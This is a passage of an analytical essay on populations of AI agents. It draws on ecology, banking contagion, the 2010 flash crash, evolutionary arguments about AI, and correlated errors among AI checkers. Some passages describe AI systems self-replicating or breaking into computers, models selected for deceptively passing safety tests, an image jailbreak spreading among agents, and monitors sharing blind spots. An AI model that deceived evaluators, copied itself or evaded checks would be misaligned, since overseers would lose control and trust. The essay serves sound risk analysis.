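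Instability can also take forms other than collapse. *Higher-order interactions in random Lotka-Volterra communities* (Sidhom and Galla, 2024) describes communities that may have many resting points, oscillate forever or fluctuate chaotically, and that can grow without limit if their members help each other too much. Prices in an unstable market of AI agents might therefore never settle, which would perhaps be no worse than a nuisance for customers.

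Stability is also not always desirable. Poley and colleagues ranked the species in their model so that those higher up gained more from each interaction on average. A steeper ranking made the community more stable, but fewer species survived and those at the bottom fared worst. A regulator who cared only about stability might accept a market in which a few firms had driven out the rest.

Sidhom and Galla think the main lesson of May's work still holds after these refinements, since too much complexity still makes the models unstable. However, Akjouj and colleagues write that May's result has never had clear support from ecological data. Real communities may be less connected than they look, far from equilibrium, or structured in particular ways, and it is hard to tell which explains why they persist.

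### From food webs to banks

May later helped bring these ideas into financial regulation. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators mostly tried to keep each bank's chance of failure low, much as a developer tests one model at a time. In 2011, Andrew Haldane and May argued in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* that regulators should look at the whole network. Haldane was then at the Bank of England, so the argument came partly from inside a regulator.

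In the *Systemic risk* model, which draws on May and Arinaminpathy (2009), each bank has loans to other banks, outside assets such as mortgages, and a cushion of capital. A shock destroys part of one bank's outside assets. If the loss is larger than the cushion, the bank fails and the banks that lent to it lose money. Suppose the failed bank had borrowed a sum equal to 20% of its assets, split evenly among ten banks of the same size. Each lender loses at most 2% of its own assets and survives if its cushion is 5%. With only two lenders, each could lose 10% and fail.

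More links make this network safer, which seems to contradict May's criterion. The results differ because the lenders here divide the loss among themselves. Haldane and May describe two other channels in which shocks are not divided and can grow as they spread. A failing bank sells assets in a hurry, which lowers their price for every bank that holds them. Banks also start to hoard cash because other banks are hoarding it.

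The distinction also applies to AI. If a group of agents shares the loss from a failed job, each agent's share shrinks as the group grows. But a false statement in a shared file stays just as false however many agents read it. Most of what AI agents pass to one another is information, so extra links between them will more often pass on harm in full, as with the price falls, than divide it, as with the loans.

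Haldane and May wanted regulators to set each bank's capital requirement according to the damage its failure would do to the system. The largest and best-connected banks, which they compared to the "super-spreaders" of a disease, would face the highest requirements. They also recommended raising requirements in booms, replacing complex networks of contracts with central clearing houses, and separating parts of the system more firmly. The international Basel III rules of the same period required extra capital from the biggest banks, though ordinary economic arguments also supported that.

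The physicist Neil Johnson objected that anyone who bases policy on a toy model should first validate it statistically. Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets* quotes him asking whether you would fly in a paper plane "scaled up to the size of a 747". The objection is fair for the model's exact thresholds. It is weaker against the recommendation that well-connected banks hold larger financial buffers, which depends only on their failures doing more harm than other banks' failures.

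### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly, according to the official investigation, as reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). A trader had wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader used an algorithm that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

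High-frequency trading programs bought contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which the official report calls a "hot potato" effect (quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*). In 14 seconds, these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

Selling a fixed share of trading volume is less cautious than it seems. High volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but a contract that changes hands ten times counts ten times. If programs passing contracts around add 50,000 to the volume in one minute, the algorithm sells 4,500 more in the next, although no lasting buyer has appeared. *sec cftc issues report on may 6 2010* (2010) reprints the investigators' warning that high volume is not a reliable sign of a market's ability to absorb sales.

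Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, compared records of individual transactions from the day of the crash with those from the three days before it. They found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell, so an auditor watching one of their programs would have seen it trade as usual.

The cause is still disputed. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official account did not convince everyone in the industry. US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with misleading the market, including on that day, by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

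The crash is better evidence for feedback between algorithms than for May's claim about size, because a few kinds of program were enough to produce it. It also illustrates how much self-regulation matters, because the selling algorithm was instructed to ignore the price, which was the most obvious reason for it to slow down. A modern AI agent might notice that something odd was happening and stop, which the algorithms of 2010 could not do, but the behavior of Anthropic's agents at the job queue suggests that we shouldn't rely on this.

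### Cascades

A simpler model leaves out equilibrium and follows one failure as it spreads. Suppose each failure causes R others on average. The first failure causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

This gives 5 failures when R is 0.8 and 20 when R is 0.95. When R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and only the size of the population or outside intervention stops the spread.

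When R is near 1, small changes in it therefore have a large effect on the expected total. If every agent in a fleet with an R of 0.95 began to catch only half of the errors it received, R would fall to 0.475 and the expected total would fall from 20 to about 2.

The average can also be misleading. Suppose the number of further failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean R. When R is 0.95, about 39% of initial failures cause no others, while the standard deviation of the total number of failures is about 87, more than four times the average. A company could see a long run of harmless incidents and conclude that its fleet was safe shortly before a very large cascade.

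*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) applies a more detailed version to false claims that language-model agents pick up from one another. Instead of one R for everybody, it uses a table P of how strongly each agent's false claims affect each other agent. If H is the list of agents' current levels of error and ε is the new error arising in each round, then

H(next round) = P·H(this round) + ε

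The largest eigenvalue of P in absolute value plays the same role as R. Old errors fade if it is below 1 and build up if it is above 1. This threshold is easier to apply than May's criterion because a company can plant a false claim in a test fleet and count how many agents adopt it.

There is some evidence that R can exceed 1 under attack. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) cites *Agent Smith*, a 2024 study by Gu and colleagues of an image that makes an agent ignore its safety rules and pass the image on. According to the study's subtitle, one image can do this to a million agents "exponentially fast". If the number of affected agents doubles each round, it grows from one to a million in 20 rounds.

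### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied system failures without equations. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but an indicator light led the operators to think it had closed, so they misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling. Each fault was minor and familiar, but nobody had planned for the combination or could see it at the time.

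Perrow thought that two features, complex interactions and tight coupling, together make such accidents unavoidable, or "normal", in the long run. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and can't easily observe. Coupling is tight when one step follows another so quickly that people have no time to intervene. A nuclear plant has both features. A dam is tightly coupled, but its interactions are simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely disrupts the others.

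A fleet of AI agents that edit shared files at machine speed would have both complex interactions and tight coupling. Perrow's theory suggests that adding another agent to check the work could backfire, because safety devices can themselves interact with other parts in unexpected ways. Loosening the coupling is often more promising. The one-minute hold on marketplace offers, for example, would reduce the advantage of speed and give people and programs time to notice an error before it spread.

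Critics of Perrow point to air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. Perrow's defenders can reply that an accident will come eventually, which makes the theory hard to refute. The theory also has no measure of complexity or coupling for calculating how many accidents to expect. It is best used as a checklist for designers.

### Ecological models of AI

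Researchers have applied ecology directly to AI for nearly a decade. *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) simulated predators and prey with up to a million agents. The predators were small neural networks that learned by trial and error. Each lost health over time and died unless it caught prey, alone or in a group that shared the catch. The two populations rose and fell in turn, much as the original Lotka–Volterra equations for one predator and one prey predict.

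This study is now mostly of historical interest. It showed that learning agents pursuing their own interests could reproduce a cycle known from nature, but its built-in rules for hunting, starvation and breeding explain much of that cycle. AI agents in a company don't die off when they run out of customers, and their owners can create or delete thousands at once.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) uses the mathematics more convincingly. It treats each state of an agent's memory as a species, whose population is the share of agents in that state. It then calculates whether a consensus, with every agent in the same state, would recover from a small disturbance. If the largest eigenvalue is negative, the consensus is stable, and its magnitude gives the speed of recovery. The inputs are the probabilities that an agent moves from one memory state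 to another after meeting a partner, which experimenters can estimate by querying a single copy of the model many times.

The closest relative of May's criterion comes from Nagaraj (2026), in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*. It concerns K generative models that keep adapting and influence one another as they do so. Let α be the strength with which each model returns to its own baseline, A a table of which models influence which, and γ the overall strength of that influence. The group loses stability when γ rises above

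γ* = α / |λ|

where λ is the most negative eigenvalue of A. Each model can stay within its own approved limits while the group drifts. For instance, if all the models influence one another equally and in the destabilising direction, |λ| is K − 1. Ten models are then stable only while γ is below a ninth of α, and a hundred only while it is below a ninety-ninth.

Nagaraj also designed a cryptographic proof that would let a company show a regulator that its table passes the test without revealing the models' weights. But the proof covers only the figures the company declares. If the company underestimates how much its models influence one another, the system may be unstable even though the proof is valid.

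Other work borrows only the language of systems models. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, compares AI regulation to efforts to stop engineering students from dropping out. Both involve feedback, adaptation and effects out of proportion to their causes, and Paz claims that the resemblance is "not merely analogical". But the data come from students, and the comparison doesn't rest on any measurement of how strongly AI systems or firms influence one another. Paz's warning that firms will rearrange their products to avoid regulatory thresholds is sensible, but similar avoidance is familiar from tax law, and predicting it doesn't require a theory of complex systems.

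### When ecology makes a prediction

McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, distinguishes toy models, which simplify a system to identify the minimum requirements for an effect, from effective theories, which accurately describe a system at a particular scale. May's criterion is a toy model of AI populations. It shows that well-regulated agents can form an unstable group, but a regulator can't use it to conclude that a market is safe with 50 agents and unsafe with 60.

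A company could test May's reasoning on a single fleet of agents. It could first add agents while holding the number of links per agent constant, then add links without adding agents. If the reasoning carries over, only the second change should make the fleet slower to recover from a deliberate disturbance. Added links between agents that react in the same direction should also slow recovery more than added links between workers and supervisors. Either prediction could turn out to be wrong, and testing them requires no data from other companies.

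Nobody can measure the links between agents across a whole economy, the strength of those links or the agents' self-regulation, so for now ecology mainly provides vocabulary. For example, a regulator learns no more from hearing a company called a "keystone species" than from hearing it called "a supplier many others depend on".

The comparison with nature might also be too reassuring. May supposed that nature must use "devious strategies" to keep large communities stable. Haldane and May add that today's ecosystems are the survivors of a very long process of evolution, whereas financial systems are recent. AI populations are more recent still, and their members can change overnight when a developer updates a model. Even if old forests and reefs are both complex and stable, that gives little reason to expect a newly connected network of agents to be stable.

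## Could AI systems evolve by natural selection?

In May's models, species grow or shrink in number, but their traits stay fixed. Natural selection changes those traits. If some AI agents are copied more than others, and the copies inherit the traits responsible, the population will gradually fill with agents that are good at getting copied, whether or not anyone wanted them.

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: the members of a population vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that caused this difference. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich start from these conditions, which don't require DNA or even life.

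### Do AI systems meet the conditions?

Variation among AI systems is easy to find. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face passed three million models by 2026, most of them made from a few originals. Agents that run on the same model can still differ in their instructions, memories and tools.

Inheritance is, if anything, stronger in AI systems than in nature. A computer can copy a model exactly, and a developer who fine-tunes a model (trains it further for some purpose) starts from the parent's weights. An AI system can also pass on what it has learned, which animals can't do through their genes. But models can also acquire traits from systems other than their parents, for example when a developer trains one model on another's output. Boudry and Friederich think this mixes the lines of descent and makes natural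 selection less effective. However, bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics partly by taking up genes from quite different lineages, which suggests that such mixing need not hinder selection. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports a suggestion that a language model could similarly find and adopt code that would help it replicate.

Models also reproduce unequally. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces 146 descendants of one IBM language model. The original had 18 direct offspring, only two of which had offspring of their own.

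So AI systems already meet all three conditions, at least formally. But people decided to make most of the copies of these systems, and the disagreement is mainly about how much that matters.

### What a 10% advantage does

Suppose a variant makes up 1% of a population of agents, and each generation it leaves 10% more copies than the ordinary version. The ratio of variant to ordinary agents starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each time. If p is the variant's share after t generations, then

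p / (1 − p) = 1.1ᵗ / 99

The variant reaches half the population when this ratio is 1, which happens at t = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 generations. Growth looks slow for a long time, with the variant at only 9% of the population after 24 generations, but it goes from half to 99% in another 48 generations.

Forty-eight generations would take less than seven weeks if agents copied themselves daily, but twelve years if each generation were a new model released every three months. The formula also does not include the reason the variant leaves more copies, which might be that it is more useful to its owners or that it is harder to delete.

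A person who chooses what to copy can override all of this. A company can cut the variant's share from 1% to zero in one generation by leaving it out of the next release, or raise it to 100% by copying nothing else.

Control is often less complete than that. Suppose an inspector finds and deletes 20% of the variant's copies each generation. Its relative growth is 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so it shrinks from 1% of the population to 0.1% in about 18 generations. Catching just over one copy in eleven would be enough to make it decline. But suppose a second variant has the same advantage and is harder to find, so the inspector catches only 5% of its copies. Its relative growth is 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045, so it spreads even as the first variant declines, going from 1% to half of the population in about 104 generations.

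### The case that selection favours selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, set off the current debate with his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. As Boudry and Friederich describe it, the argument starts from competition between AI developers. The developers' systems differ, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones, so Lewontin's conditions hold. In nature, selection usually produces creatures that put their own survival first. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when it helps relatives or when others are likely to return the favour. Hendrycks thought these circumstances were unlikely to apply to AI systems far more capable than people, so he expected selfish and domineering systems to win out. Since software can reproduce and change much faster than animals, people would have little time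 to respond.

The biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels are more cautious about the present. Their paper *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, April 2026) argues that current trends may soon produce AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution, and it distinguishes two ways this could happen. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment, where success just means leaving more copies, and human control erodes.

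In Tierra, an early experiment in digital evolution, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and no person chooses which ones survive. Experiments like this have produced parasites, parasites of those parasites, and deception, even though the programs were far too simple to plan anything.

This is why Müller and colleagues don't think the danger has to wait for AGI. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the mammals it infects. The summary adds that an AI that replicated efficiently would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. Rabies shows that a replicator can do harm without being intelligent, but it has never come close to wiping out its hosts, so it doesn't show that such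 a replicator could threaten everyone.

Müller and colleagues also doubt that selectively breeding AI systems would stay safe. Farmers have bred cows for milk and maize for size, and neither trait helps the organism escape human control. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help a system deceive the people who are supposed to control it.

They also warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select for ways around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The institute's summary calls for central human control over the reproduction of AI systems that is "absolute and complete". The example of the two variants supports the warning, but "absolute" is probably too strong. An inspector who caught more than one in eleven copies of every variant would stop them from spreading without being perfect. Smallpox died out even though vaccination was never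 perfect, but it is the only human infectious disease that people have eradicated, so the pessimism has some basis. It's also hard to see how anyone could control copying centrally when millions of models are already public and anyone can download and copy them.

### The case that AI is domesticated

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but note that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, and often killed the ones that bit people. In their view, Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that follow only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants reproduce.

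In a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, organisms copy themselves accurately but not perfectly, inherit only from their parents and change in small steps that nobody planned. AI development differs on most of these counts. GPT-5, for example, did not come from competition among slightly different copies that GPT-4 made of itself. Engineers make large, deliberate changes, borrow ideas from rivals and have some idea of what each change will do.

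Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it escapes that control. A domesticated system can still be dangerous, but the danger then comes from what its breeders want. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

Not all biologists define domestication by human control. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, argue that domestic species arose from a wider range of interactions with people. House cats, for instance, mostly choose their own mates. AI agents that people own but rarely check might end up in a similar position, and calling them domesticated would tell us little about how selection was changing them.

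Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that knows how people select models and hides its selfishness in order to be chosen. They reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so natural selection can't be what made it selfish. That is a fair answer to this version of the objection, but selection can produce deception without any selfish motive. Barnyard grass, which has no motives, evolved to look like rice in fields weeded by hand, because farmers pulled up the plants they could tell apart from rice. Developers who reject models that look unsafe could similarly favour models that merely look safe, if such models arise and pass on the trait.

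### Many breeders

Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* responds to the *Evolvable AI* paper. *PNAS* published a condensed version of the response in July 2026 as a letter called *Domesticated, not feral*. Much of the disagreement is about current practice. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that produce modified versions of themselves, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents reproduce, so the agents still compete under rules set by people.

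Müller and colleagues point out that nobody controls models whose weights are public. Hobbyists, companies and criminals all copy and modify them, and a model that its developer made docile may later face selection for holding people's attention or getting past filters. Boudry replies that these people are still breeders, as were the thousands of medieval farmers who shaped crops with no central plan. Even a scammer who keeps the most manipulative model is choosing it for a human purpose. Breeders with different tastes also select for different traits, which makes it less likely that one selfish type will take over.

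This seems right about where the purposes come from, but it is less reassuring about the results. A scammer who copies a model because it is good at avoiding detection selects for that trait as effectively as a blind process would. Different breeders may also want the same traits. Most buyers want an agent that keeps working when it meets an obstacle, and that persistence could be a problem if the obstacle is a safety check.

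Boudry also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, since chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so this is weak evidence about whether an agent that can write code and rent servers, and therefore has the means to copy itself, would stay under control.

Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that many have escaped domestication even though domestication can make them less fit for the wild. Boudry agrees that feral AI would be hard to eliminate, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. Similarly, parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Boudry's expectation is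 reasonable as long as defenders can adapt about as fast as feral AI. Boudry concedes that it would be wrong if an AI with a slight advantage improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond, but considers that very implausible.

### The authors' reply

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so rare but catastrophic faults may escape them. For example, if a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of never seeing it happen.

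Müller and colleagues also cite two papers, from 2025 and 2026, in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by breaking into other computers. They accept that these abilities did not come from evolution, but say the abilities make an ecosystem possible. Given the stakes, they think governments should plan for the worst outcome that experts consider credible.

Boudry responded again in an essay, *What Does AI Want?*, arguing that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Boudry added that precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led countries to burn more fossil fuel, and that a language model gains nothing by deceiving someone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works.

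Developers select models somewhat as breeders select dogs, but a badly bred model can do harm more widely than a badly bred dog because it may run in thousands of places at once. A model's behaviour in most conversations doesn't affect whether it is copied, but its behaviour in the tests developers use to choose between models does. If one version gets the best score by behaving deceptively in the test, its developer may release it and so spread the weights that produce that behaviour. A single round of this is a bad choice by the developer, and it would become evolution only if it happened repeatedly, with each generation inheriting the trait from the one before.

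The two sides are closer on policy than their exchange suggests, since Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They disagree about whether ordinary AI development already resembles an ecosystem closely enough to need emergency controls.

### What model family trees show

Laufer and colleagues compiled the largest dataset on inheritance among real models. They collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked each model to its parent where the developer had named one. Some families go back nearly 40 generations.

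In one comparison of models' metadata, the short labels that record things like licence, languages and task, models in the same family were much more alike than models picked at random. But siblings, which developers had fine-tuned from the same parent, resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random mutation would not produce this pattern. Suppose each child independently keeps any given label with probability 0.85. A child then matches its parent 85% of the time, while two siblings both keep the label only 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%, of the time. For siblings to resemble each other more than they resemble the parent, they must often be changing in the same way.

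| Trait | Which way it drifts from parent to child |
|---|---|
| Licence | From commercial or restrictive terms to looser ones; 15% of children have a different licence from their parent |
| Language | From many languages to a few, and above all to English |
| Documentation | To about half the length, and more often computer-generated |
| Task | Roughly from basic language processing to generating text and images, then to classification; 23% of children change task |

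Boudry and Friederich could take this as evidence that human purposes direct the changes, but it also fits the worry about decentralised control. Some of the original licences required anyone who shared a modified model to include the same terms, yet many descendant models no longer carry them. Developers who can't get people to keep a licence may also find it hard to get them to keep a safety feature.

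Still, none of these trends is evidence of natural selection. They describe how children differ from their parents, and could occur even if every model had the same number of offspring. To find selection, Laufer and colleagues would have to show that models with a certain trait have more descendants because of it. The labels also don't directly measure how a model behaves. A model could lose its Portuguese label and still respond in Portuguese, or keep the same labels after its developer trained it to ignore safety rules.

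### Change without selection

Gilestro applies population genetics to models that learn from earlier models. Each child trains on a sample of n outputs from its parent. Rare items can drop out of the sample by chance, in the way that rare surnames disappear from small villages. Let H be diversity, the probability that two randomly chosen items differ. On average it falls from its starting value H₀ according to

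Hₜ = H₀(1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With 200 outputs per generation, half the diversity disappears after about 138 generations even though no output has an advantage, a process biologists call genetic drift.

Adding real data slows the loss of diversity, and the effect depends on the number of real examples rather than their share of the training set. As long as they are a small minority, m real examples per generation preserve about 2m/(2m + 1) of the original diversity, so one example preserves about two thirds and ten preserve about 95%. Preserving rare items takes many more. If something appears once in 10,000 real examples, a developer who adds 10,000 of them each generation has only a 63% chance of including it in any given generation.

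AI populations could therefore become less safe even if no selfish variant outcompetes the others. If a model has learned to handle a rare emergency carefully, its descendants could lose that habit because the emergency hardly ever came up in their training. Developers could prevent this by continuing to include such emergencies in training, which is much easier than fighting an evolving opponent.

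Gilestro also ran three lineages of small language models for six generations, adding a new skill to each lineage every generation. Lineages that merged their weights with another lineage every generation ended with 27% accuracy, compared with about 80% for those that never merged. Rejecting any merge that made a lineage worse prevented this drop. Gilestro also tested selection by replacing the weakest lineage with a copy of the strongest after each generation. This raised average performance early on but made almost no difference by the end. Six generations with a fixed set of skills may be too few to show much, but the result does show that selection won't always be the main influence on a population of models.

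In nature the environment determines which organisms succeed, but in a population of models, Gilestro writes, "the criterion is written by whoever runs it". That supports Boudry's view that people are still the breeders. But selection favors whatever the criterion rewards, even when the criterion is flawed. In one of Gilestro's simulations, agents that gained points only for agreeing with one another settled confidently on a wrong answer.

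### What would settle the disagreement

The decisive evidence that AI was evolving by natural selection would be a trait that the agents' owners were trying to remove, such as evading shutdown, becoming more common over several generations because agents with the trait left more descendants. An AI copying itself to another computer would be alarming, but it wouldn't show that AI was evolving, because a program that makes perfect copies doesn't change.

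Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose records that would make such an observation possible. Developers of powerful agents would log how prompts, memories, tools and modified models descend from one another. They would also check whether a system can create new copies, pass on changes, generate variations, face selection and reach outside resources. With complete records of 10,000 agents, even a 10% advantage in copying would soon be visible. A variant that started with 100 agents would have about 255 after ten generations if the population stayed the same size. Investigators would then need to find out whether people had chosen to copy it.

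Nobody has reported such a trend, but that settles little, because Müller and colleagues don't claim it has already started. Their warning that breeding itself can go wrong is easier to test now. An outside body could run safety tests that developers never see on each new generation of models. If models kept improving on the developers' own tests while doing worse on the hidden ones, selection would be a leading possible explanation, and lineage records could show whether the trait had passed from one generation to the next. If models improved on both for many generations, Boudry's comparison with domestication would look much stronger.

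## Are AI systems independent enough to check one another?

Each new generation of models needs outside testing, and when agents exchange millions of messages, other AI systems will do much of the checking. People who hold the population view often see this as one of its attractions, because if many AI systems have different owners and aims, some can watch the others.

Evans and colleagues want governments to build AI systems that check other AI systems. A labour department's AI would audit a company's hiring algorithm for bias, and a court's AI would assess whether an executive agency's risk scores meet constitutional standards. Private systems would also check government ones. They write that the alternative is a financial regulator sending business graduates with spreadsheets to catch AI-assisted trading platforms colluding.

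Drexler makes a more ambitious claim, that people could safely get useful answers from superintelligent systems they don't trust. Several systems would propose answers, and others would check those answers for errors and deception. A dishonest answer would get through only if every critic missed it or kept quiet.

Both proposals need checkers that fail separately, which copies of one model, like the reviewing agents in Anthropic's enzyme search, may not do.

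### The effective number of checkers

Suppose n checkers each score a piece of work for risk, and a company averages the scores. Each score has a random error with variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between two checkers' errors. The error in the average then has variance

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With independent checkers, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/n. The correlated group is therefore worth only as much as this many independent checkers:

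n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | 5 checkers | 20 checkers | 100 checkers | Most that any number can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which sounds harmless, turns 100 checkers into about 9.

For safety, the worst case is a fault that every checker misses. Suppose five checkers each miss 10% of faults. If they fail independently, all five miss the same fault once in 100,000 times (0.1⁵). But if half of each checker's misses, or 5% of all faults, fall in a blind spot that all five share, then at least 5% of faults get past everyone, which is at least 5,000 times as many. A sixth checker with the same blind spot would catch none of the faults in it.

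The average correlation between checkers' errors isn't enough to determine how often they all miss the same fault, as Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* Suppose there are four equally common kinds of fault and two groups of three checkers. In the first group, all three checkers miss one kind, and each of the other kinds is missed by a different checker. In the second group, all three checkers catch one kind, and each of the other kinds is missed by a different pair. Every checker in both groups misses half of all faults, and the correlation between any two checkers in the same group is zero. Yet a quarter of faults get past all three checkers in the first group, while at least one checker catches every fault in the second.

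### How alike are the models' mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. This measure avoids treating two good models as alike merely because both are usually right. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had guessed at random among the wrong options. Across 349 models on a second set of questions, most with ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

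Random guessing is a weak baseline, because multiple-choice questions include wrong options meant to tempt. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both missed, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

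*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested how similarity between models affects their judgments of one another. Nine models acted as judges, marking 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is justified, because a capable judge will resemble other capable models, which deserve high marks. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

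Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. If the trend continues, people will rely on AI checkers most when models are too capable for people to find their errors, and the checkers will then be most likely to miss those errors too.

Those models are now old, but newer ones give similar results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the 1,000 items. When they were unanimous,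 they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same quality.

Some of these sentences are ambiguous, so a few of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.7 independent judges. By a rougher estimate, panels of ten people counted as 4.0 to 5.8, so people also share errors, though fewer. Agreement among the models was still informative, since their majority answer was right 91% of the time when they were unanimous and 63% when they weren't.

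Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair in Kohli's panel, with a correlation of 0.60. Their errors had a correlation of 0.74 in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compares forecasts on 568 questions. The average across three companies' models was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while a cluster of lower-scoring models had an average of 0.90. The studies used different model versions, but they also used different tasks, and two models that check each other well on one task may be nearly useless as checks on another.

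Chen directly measured how often every model fails on the same problem, using 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 competition mathematics problems, every model failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems, and a wrong answer key or an over-strict automatic marker could produce the same result as a shared blind spot. Still, it suggests that the 5% in the example of five checkers is plausible.

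AI systems also miss the same things in ordinary office work. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) describes how four AI systems searched company filings for the thresholds in debt covenants, which are conditions a borrower promises a lender to meet, such as keeping debt below a set multiple of earnings. All four missed the threshold in an estimated one in eight of the filings that stated one. The researcher sampled 16 of these shared misses and found none in which the systems had simply overlooked a clause in front of them. The more likely causes are things different models can have in common, such as the extract they receive or the definition they work from. The one-in-eight estimate relies on other AI models that read the filings in full, so the true figure could be higher if those models also missed thresholds.

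### Monoculture

A monoculture is a population in which most systems share a model, data or a supplier, and so tend to err together. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the crops across a region planted with one variety. Computer security researchers borrowed it for networks in which every machine runs the same software. On this view, uniformity is efficient in normal times but dangerous when something unexpected happens.

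*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm in normal times too. In its model, two firms each hire one person, in random order, and each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. Suppose three people apply and one is far better than the others. Each recruiter ranks the best applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time and last 20% of the time. The algorithm does better, with 70%, 15% and 15%.

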